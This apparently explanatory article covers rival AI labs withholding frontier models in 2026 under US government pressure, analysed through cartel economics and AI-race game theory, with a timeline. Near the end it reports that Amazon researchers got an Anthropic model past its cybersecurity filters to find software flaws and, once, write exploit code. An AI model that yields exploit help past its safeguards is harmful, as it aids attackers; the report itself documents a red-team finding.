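# Coordinated withholding of frontier AI models by rival labs under government pressure

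## What it means for rival labs to hold back models together

In 2026 several rival AI companies, known in the industry as labs, held back some of their most capable models during the same months, partly because the US government ordered or asked them to. In June the government stepped in against new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American labs, within two weeks of each other. In September the heads of four competing labs publicly backed slower development. Economists have studied whether similar restraint lasts in cartels, in which rivals act together to limit output or competition, usually to raise profits. Some cartels hold for years, while others break down because a member cheats or a competitor that never joined takes the market.

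Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A lab withholds one when it keeps the model, or a stage of work on it, from people who would otherwise have had it. The restraint is joint when several rivals do this at once, whether by agreement, order or request. In mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, but Siegler admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

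### Where a lab can hold a model back

A developer can hold back a model at four points: the start of training, use inside the company, limited release to selected customers, and general release. OpenAI used all four in the summer of 2026. It gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It waited until July 9 to release the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

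OpenAI stopped much earlier with a later model, Astra. On August 7, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, a danger level in its own safety framework. It also paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then the company planned to release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers,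 so one model can be at two of the points at once.

A lab can also withdraw a model after releasing it. Anthropic's model Fable 5 was already on general release when the company switched it off on June 12 in response to a government directive. Anthropic could do this because it controlled its customers' access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them.

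Outsiders can see releases far more easily than training or internal use. Customers notice at once when a product disappears, and a rival can find out what is on sale by trying to buy it. Training happens inside a lab's own computing clusters, and the public mostly hears about it from the lab. The company itself announced OpenAI's two-week pause, for example, and did so afterwards. Even then the reason is hard to check, because a lab short of chips looks much the same from outside as a lab acting out of caution. Siegler listed several cynical explanations for the August slowdown: the labs wanted to shut out competitors, they wanted to rein in spending before selling shares to the public, or they had run out of computing power.

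Anyone could check whether labs kept to the June restrictions, because those concerned releases. The September pledges are harder to verify because they concerned work that rivals cannot see, and a lab that broke one might go unnoticed for months. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), is about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which models become more capable, without stopping. Pacing takes place largely in training and internal use. Amodei asked every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like an employee's, and called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

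### Orders, requests and the prospect of a law

A binding order is the strongest kind of pressure. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice addressed to one company, which required a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It also objected that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*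 (2026). Whether export control law covers merely using a model was a new legal question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), but Anthropic complied without waiting for it to be settled.

A request backed by a possible order is formally weaker than an order. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), described this as the first time the government had asked an American lab to restrict a launch in advance. President Trump had told agencies on June 2 to build a framework for vetting models, but the framework did not exist yet, and OpenAI said it was phasing the rollout at the government's request, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company made clear it would have preferred to release the model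 another way. But it had just watched the Commerce Department take a rival's product off the market, so it did not need an explicit threat to guess what a refusal might bring.

The prospect of legislation puts pressure on all the labs at once, though it works more slowly. Lawmakers were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. When the four lab heads endorsed a slower pace on September 12, Berkowitz (2026) suggested in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that publicly putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. But the prospect of legislation only influences the labs if they believe it is real, and three days later ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither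 Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. The threat has since become more credible. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* that would let the government block dangerous models. Democrats will also control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

Some of the year's withholding happened without a government order or request, as far as outsiders can tell. Claw Times, a minor news site, reported that in April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find software flaws on its own. OpenAI attributed its August pauses to security incidents and its own safety framework. Pressure also came from inside the companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported a July letter in which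 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary.

### The game theory in words

Suppose two labs each have a powerful new model ready. Both would rather hold back together than release together, perhaps because a rushed launch could cause an accident that hurts them both. But each lab does best if it releases while the other waits, and worst if it waits while the other releases. Releasing is therefore the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both release and end up worse off than if they had both waited. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

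Labs, however, face one another again with every new generation of models. A lab that defects, meaning that it breaks a joint restraint openly or in secret while others keep to it, can expect its rivals to drop their restraint in response. It may then lose more from the end of cooperation than it gained from its head start. Fear of retaliation deters defection only if rivals find out reasonably soon, so it works better against launches, which they can see, than against training runs, which they cannot.

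All this assumes that each lab would race ahead if it could do so without consequences. A lab that fears its own model may prefer to wait even if its rivals don't, in which case it faces no dilemma. OpenAI's August pause may be an example, since no rival had promised to match it.

The threat of retaliation can't restrain a competitor that never promised to hold back its models. For the American labs, the most important such competitors are Chinese. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and Amodei conceded that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers that lead far too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international deal.

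Rivals can also end up restrained together without communicating directly. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, they coordinate through a common partner, here a government. Events in June came close to that pattern. The Commerce Department dealt with Anthropic, White House offices dealt with OpenAI, and for a few days both labs' newest models were off general sale. Neither lab defected before the government ended the restraint. It terminated the Anthropic directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, and then lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 after its own tests, as Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

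In September, the lab heads answered one another directly and in public. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. The president brought the companies together, and they also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### How withholding for safety differs from a cartel

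A textbook cartel cuts output to raise prices, and its members share the gain. Labs that withhold models for safety have a different stated purpose and may well lose money. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing involved. Profit gives cartel members a reason to stay in the arrangement, so labs that lose money by holding back need some other reason to keep doing so, such as fear of an accident or of the government.

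Customers face the same reduced supply in either case. On September 18, four subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that an agreement among rivals to progress more slowly than they would if they competed gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they object to the rivals settling the matter among themselves, not to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

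Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate here, because a lab could sincerely fear its models and still profit from a slower race. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a cartel also protects its members from being undercut. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up protecting the firms they are supposed to restrain.

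### The players and the events of 2026

Four American labs backed pacing in September. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Mythos and Fable. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs, makes Gemini. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes Grok. Meta was not part of that day's exchange, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House accord, as did the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, took part in neither the exchange nor the accord.

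The White House was slow to favor restraint. In 2025 it saw AI as a race, mainly against China, that a hands-off policy would help America win, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The accord still leaves the companies to police themselves and mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, issued the June order to Anthropic, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6. Amodei (2026) asked for firmer rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would limit how fast AI improves itself. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

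| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview from general release | Claw Times |
| June 2 | Trump orders a framework for vetting models before release | Fortune |
| June 12 | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both | Anthropic |
| June 25 | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Axios |
| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies | Axios |
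| June 30 | Commerce terminates its directive to Anthropic | Digital Policy Alert |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally | Axios |
| July 28 | 1,134 lab employees ask Washington for a way to pace AI | Stan |
| August 7 | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Axios |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause | OpenAI |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its large training run | OpenAI |
| September 12 | The heads of four rival labs back a slower pace | Berkowitz |
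| September 18 | Subscribers file an antitrust suit against the four labs | Huamani |
| September 26 | Fortune reports a second training pause at OpenAI | Fortune |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Mascellino |
| November 30 | Amodei publishes principles for legislation | Amodei |
| Early December | Three bills with power to block models are before Congress or in draft | Hashim and colleagues |

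## When rivals keep to a joint restraint and when they break it

A joint restraint lasts as long as every member expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the restraint. Because the same labs face this choice with every generation of models, economists would treat it as a repeated game. The simplest version has two labs and a few payoffs, and requires only a little algebra.

### The repeated game

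Each lab either withholds or releases its newest model in each period of, say, three months. A lab earns C if both withhold, D if it releases alone and P if both release. In the example below, C is 10, D is 18 and P is 6, in arbitrary units of profit, and a lab that withholds while its rival releases earns nothing. Each entry is one lab's profit for one period.

| | Rival withholds | Rival releases |
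|---|---|---|
| Lab withholds | C = 10 | 0 |
| Lab releases | D = 18 | P = 6 |

If the labs met only once, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better by releasing whether its rival withheld (18 rather than 10) or released (6 rather than 0). When they meet every period, each lab can make its own restraint depend on its rival's. Suppose each lab withholds until the other defects, then releases in every later period, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger. Suppose also that the government catches a defector with probability q and imposes a one-time penalty F, so the expected penalty for defecting is qF.

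Patience enters through the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next period's payoff counts today. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 next period counts as 9 now, and the same profit one period later counts as 8.1. A lab that withholds forever therefore earns

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A lab that defects earns D once, minus the expected penalty, and then P in every later period:

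(D − qF) + δP / (1 − δ).

Restraint holds if withholding is worth at least as much as defecting. Multiplying both amounts by (1 − δ) gives the condition

C ≥ (1 − δ)(D − qF) + δP.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the defector's high payoff in one period and its lower payoffs in the periods that follow. A more patient lab gives more weight to the lower payoffs.

With no penalty, restraint holds in the example if 10 ≥ 18 − 12δ, so δ must be at least 0.67. An expected penalty of 4 cuts the defector's first-period profit from 18 to 14 and lowers the threshold to 0.5. An expected penalty of 8 cuts that profit to 10, which is what the lab would earn by withholding, so restraint holds at any δ.

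Labs are unlikely to break such a restraint out of ordinary impatience. With three-month periods, a lab with a δ of only 0.67 would value a dollar due in a year at about 20 cents. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a quarterly δ of about 0.98.

Secrecy makes the condition much harder to meet. A lab that hides its defection for three periods collects 18 in each period before its rival reacts. With no penalty, the condition becomes 10 ≥ 18 − 12δ³, so δ must be at least about 0.87.

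The threat of retaliation also deters less if the race may end before rivals can retaliate. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance in each period that some lab gains a decisive lead, after which nothing the others do matters. Each lab then has to multiply its discount factor by 0.7, the chance that the race continues. A patient lab with δ = 0.95 behaves as if its δ were 0.665, just below the threshold. With a 10 percent chance, the figure would be 0.855, which is enough to sustain restraint if rivals notice defection at once but too low if it stays hidden for three periods. Even this calculation overstates how well restraint holds, because it assumes that a defector is no more likely than any other lab to win the race.

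Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee restraint. Mutual release is also stable, because a lab that expects its rival to release does better by releasing too. Labs that could sustain a joint restraint may therefore never start one.

### When holding back loses money

Rivals can punish a defector only by ending the restraint, which does not hurt a lab that loses money by withholding. Suppose each lab earns C = 5 when both withhold and 6 when both release. Without a penalty, the condition would hold only if δ were above 1, which is impossible. After the rival retaliates, the defector earns 6 instead of the 5 it earned under the restraint, so the threat of retaliation does not deter it.

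Only a heavy government penalty can then sustain the restraint. At δ = 0.9, the condition becomes 5 ≥ 0.1(18 − qF) + 5.4, so the expected penalty qF must be at least 22, which is more than the defector's profit from releasing alone. If the government had an even chance of catching the defector, the penalty F would have to be at least 44.

Patience now makes restraint harder, because a patient lab weighs a single fine against a long series of slightly better periods. At δ = 0.95 the expected fine has to reach 32. A recurring penalty avoids this problem. At δ = 0.9 an expected penalty of 2.2 in every period is enough, and a smaller one will deter a more patient lab. Keeping a defector's product off the market is a recurring penalty, since the lab loses sales for as long as the order stands.

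Fear of an accident can restore the labs' own reason to hold back. If the danger to its own business cuts a lab's profit by 3 whenever it releases, D falls to 15 and P to 3. With C still at 5, the threat of retaliation deters release again, provided δ is at least 0.83. Labs that believe their own warnings may then need no penalty. A lab that privately thinks the danger is small, or expects others to bear the damage, will hold back only while the government makes it. Restraint can also raise profits, since a limit on everyone's output may soften competition, as some export quotas have.

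### Labs that are behind, and larger groups

The condition has to hold for each lab separately. A freeze preserves the existing ranking, which suits the leader better than it suits a lab trying to catch up. If the trailing lab earns 8 instead of 10 while everyone withholds, and its other payoffs stay the same, its threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.83. It may then defect from a restraint that the leader would keep.

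Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar pattern in a game between two countries. Each country decides once whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, or to race at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake a careful leader. Both may race when they are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins.

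A larger group is harder to hold together. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on cartels, gives the standard argument. Suppose n identical firms share a monopoly profit equally, and a firm that undercuts the others takes all of it for one period, after which competition wipes out everyone's profit. A cheater gains the same one-period profit in a cartel of any size, but each member's share from cooperating shrinks as the cartel grows. For the cartel to last, each firm's discount factor, the value it places on a dollar of profit next period relative to a dollar now, must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.83 for six.

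### Secret cheating and false alarms

Modern research on cheating in cartels starts with *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964), which treats collusion as a problem of information. A member that secretly breaks an agreement earns more than one that keeps it, so the others have to enforce it, which mostly means detecting violations. Once rivals know about a price cut, they match it, and the cheat loses its advantage.

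Stigler showed why it is hard for a cartel member to cheat on a large scale without being caught. Suppose a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one secret discount. If a firm gives the discount to 100 customers, there is a 63 percent chance that the rival hears of at least one. With 1,000 customers, the rival is almost certain to hear of one. It is therefore safer for a cartel member to give secret discounts to a few large buyers than to many small ones.

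By the same argument, a lab might hide a limited release for a while, though not a general one. Stigler thought the basic sign of cheating was that a firm won business it would not otherwise have had, and a training run wins no business until the lab releases the model. Some colluding firms inspected one another's accounts, but Stigler thought even this gave limited assurance.

According to Stigler, cartels that can't detect cheating quickly can either keep prices close to the competitive level, so that cheating gains little, or limit the agreement to areas where they can enforce it. For labs, this would mean either a mild slowdown or a promise that covers only releases.

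Suspicious evidence may also have an innocent explanation. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose about 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. Bad luck could explain that, but losing 400 rounds out of 1,000 would suggest a loaded die. Labs can't wait for that much evidence. If one lab's new model is far better than its rivals expected, the lab may have broken its promise, or its researchers may have found a more efficient method within the rules.

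If rivals excused every such jump, any lab could cheat and claim a breakthrough. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can survive this problem. Their firms see only the market price, not one another's output, and the price falls both when a rival overproduces and when demand is weak. Whenever it drops below an agreed trigger price, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then resume colluding.

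No firm cheats in this equilibrium. Every firm can work out that weak demand caused the low price, but they all carry out the punishment anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they didn't. A price war that looks like a cartel's collapse may therefore be the cartel enforcing its rules.

False alarms make restraint less valuable and so harder to sustain. In the original example, with C at 10 and permanent retaliation, the required δ rises from 0.67 to 0.70 if an innocent jump ends the restraint in one period out of 20, and to 0.83 if this happens in one period out of five. Temporary punishments reduce the loss from each mistake, but they also deter less.

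Green and Porter's solution only partly fits AI. They assume a stable industry in which every firm watches the same public signal, whereas AI changes quickly and each lab knows different things about its rivals. A price war also has little lasting effect once prices recover, but labs that race for three months keep the capabilities they gained, so any new restraint starts from a more dangerous point.

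### How long cartels last

Theory can't settle how often cheating ends a cartel, so Levenstein and Suslow compared studies of real cartels. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year, others lasted five to ten years, and a few survived for decades. A 1990 attempt to fix the price of aluminum phosphide, a pesticide, collapsed within the year, after a major producer refused to cooperate. Makers of sorbates, a type of food preservative, colluded from 1979 to 1997.

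Cheating caused fewer breakdowns than Stigler's theory might suggest, although the evidence is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow counted 50 periods of collusion in 19 industries that other researchers had studied closely. New competitors were the main cause of disruption in just over a third of them. Disputes over how to divide the market or revise the agreement ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than one in ten. Internal conflict played a larger role in broader samples of international cartels. One study of 71 cartels attributed about a quarter of breakdowns to cheating and disagreement, and another of 29 cartels attributed 59 percent to them. These broader studies often count secret cheating and open quarrels together, which explains some of the difference.

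The cartels in these studies aren't a random sample. Prosecutors chose some, and historians chose others because they left good records or had interesting histories. The studies omit undiscovered cartels, and attempts that failed in their first weeks may have left no trace.

Members of successful cartels put their effort into watching one another and resorted to price wars less than theory predicts. Some cartels sold everything through a joint agency, so members could not offer secret discounts. Members of several European cartels sent their production and sales figures to a Swiss company called Fides, which sent back the combined totals. An outside body that inspects AI labs and reports to all of them could do a similar job.

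Later work supports this preference for monitoring. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) estimated what made international cartels more or less likely to end. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to, and Levenstein and Suslow concluded that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." This fits poorly with Green and Porter's view that price wars are a routine part of keeping a cartel together. It is consistent with the grim trigger, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The finding suggests that labs already retaliating against one another would be close to the end of their restraint.

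The 2011 study also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. The δ in the game is therefore specific to each company. A lab that urgently needs revenue could break the restraint even when its rivals can wait.

Government support seems to help joint restraints last. In one sample, Japanese export cartels, which the state actively backed, lasted an average of ten years, the longest average in any of the broad studies. A restraint that a government organizes can also outlast the government's role in it. In the United States, the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let whole industries write codes of "fair competition" that were exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935, but steel producers apparently went on cooperating. A study cited by Levenstein and Suslow concluded that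 the recovery program had taught them how to collude.

AI differs from most of these industries in ways that should shorten a joint restraint. Several studies in the survey link fast-growing demand to shorter-lived cartels, possibly because rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts new competitors. Technological change helped to end four of the 54 cartels in one sample, including those in rubber and zinc. Cartel members also usually made money, so if labs lose money by withholding models, the cartel record probably overstates how long their restraint would last.

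### Models of the AI race

Game-theory models of AI races add the risk of a disaster that harms every competitor. The best-known early example is *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the rules, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The safety level reflects how likely the team is to avoid a disaster, and if one happens, every team gets zero.

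Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and chooses safety of 0.3, for a score of 0.3. A less capable team at 0.5 can win by choosing safety of only 0.1, for a score of 0.4. The winning team's AI then has a 90 percent chance of causing disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

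In the repeated game, knowing what rivals are doing makes restraint possible. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose only once, so they cannot retaliate, and knowing more about one another increases the risk instead. The later *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that information can raise or lower the risk. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close may cut corners to win.

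The two views can both be right, depending on what labs reveal. Evidence that a rival has kept its promise supports restraint, while news that the rival is only weeks behind may push a lab to speed up. An inspector could in principle report compliance without revealing exactly how far along each lab is, though a promise about the pace of development may be hard to verify without measuring progress.

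Researchers also disagree about whether the threat of a worse disaster makes restraint more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner gains a large advantage, players may race however terrible the shared catastrophe would be. The argument is strongest when a lab expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway, because waiting would then give up the advantage without removing the danger.

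Roussel and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, because in their game a country that pauses can still win, and its caution then makes the outcome safer. If both countries consider a loss of control bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. Which conclusion holds depends on whether one player's caution changes the chance of disaster. It does if that player is well ahead, but it may make little difference if several others are equally close to building the same system.

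In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied pacing in a model much closer to the repeated game. Two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

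The result depends mainly on how dangerous a race would be, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize in one number, the effective hazard. It also depends on how much a firm's profit grows with its own capability (α) and shrinks with its rival's (β):

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to sustain permanent pacing, and racing is stable.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.
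- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 90 percent of full speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing could then hold even when the danger is much smaller, because the firms would give up less growth to keep in step with safety research.

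When the firms can see each other's progress immediately, a version of the grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing. Over a wide range of risks, it does so if and only if each firm does at least as well under permanent pacing as in a permanent race (C ≥ P in the simple game). Patience still affects those two values, but δ no longer has to meet a separate threshold, because a defector has no time to gain before its rival responds.

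Secrecy brings back the temptation to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can hide its internal progress for a fixed time before deployment. If safety research runs at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and keeps it even if its rival then races too. At moderate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay before deployment is short enough, while at high levels it can survive any delay. They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators.

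Unlike in the simple game, a lab that is behind in their model's pacing equilibrium races at full speed until it catches up. The leader decides when to stop and wait for it, so pacing between unequal firms can require the leader to give up its lead. The model has only two firms, and safety research in the model advances at the same rate whatever they do. A slowdown might look more attractive if labs could use the time and computing power to speed up that research.

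*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a much gloomier result. It models three labs competing for a commercial prize that is easier to win by arriving early. A catastrophe at any one lab ruins all three, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In the paper's example, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent.

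Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Adding labs makes this worse. With four labs instead of two, a lab requires roughly twice the safety benefit before it will accept another month of delay.

Gan's model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in what the labs can do. Each of Gan's labs chooses one level of research effort and sticks to it, so it can't threaten to speed up if a rival breaks its word. That threat is what sustains pacing in the repeated game. Gan's numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. The model is most useful for showing what happens when labs can't observe or respond to one another's choices.

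Even a restraint that rivals can monitor may weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development but keep adding computing power. The trailing country could secretly resume work, and each month of new chips would let it catch up faster. In the paper's example, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it resumed work at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumed two years later. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring.

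In this example, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring until almost 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The simple game doesn't capture this change over time because its payoffs are fixed. If labs keep buying chips during a slowdown, the temptation to defect can grow even while everyone keeps the agreement.

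## The American release restrictions of summer 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to joint restraint at the end of June 2026, when for five days neither sold its newest model to the general public. Both had been limiting access to some models by choice since the spring, and the government's role in their launches kept growing until the autumn.

### Limited releases in the spring

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access only to 11 partners and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Google, a rival frontier lab, was one of the 11 partners. Anthropic hoped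 to offer similar models widely once it had safeguards that could block dangerous uses.

Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for its partners, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. OpenAI later charged $5 and $30 for its best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos's high price and restricted supply resemble what a cartel aims for, but the model may have been expensive to run. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* cited a Wall Street Journal source who worried that wider access would use up computing power the government needed.

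Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach fear-based marketing, then restricted OpenAI's own cybersecurity model in much the same way, according to *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. On May 7, OpenAI gave that model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it did not expect the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which was already on general release. It had mainly trained the new model to refuse fewer security requests. Anthropic had withheld a whole model, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and withheld only the riskiest behavior. OpenAI's method gives up far less revenue, but it depends on filters that users may learn to get around. By October, Anthropic had adopted a similar method, with three levels of access for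 security professionals.

Anthropic's caution with Mythos gained less time than the company had hoped. It had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran both models through a simulated attack on a company. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts and Mythos did so in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to tell which model was better at the task.

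In the spring, the White House had already opposed, on security grounds, a plan by Anthropic to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, according to Futurism. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it worked with the government and others for several weeks before adding about 150 organizations on June 2. Officials had apparently dropped their objection by then.

### A voluntary process on paper

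Also on June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had rejected a stronger draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether an unfinished model counted as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passed a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency would set. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government could choose together. Because this period came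 before even a limited release, the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Agencies therefore cannot base a licensing scheme on the order, but it does not ban licensing under other laws, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under those laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

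### The order to Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked a wide range of cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a few Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 in advance and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

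Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the filters. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After officials learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the June 12 order requiring a license for foreign access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with them as a "deemed export".

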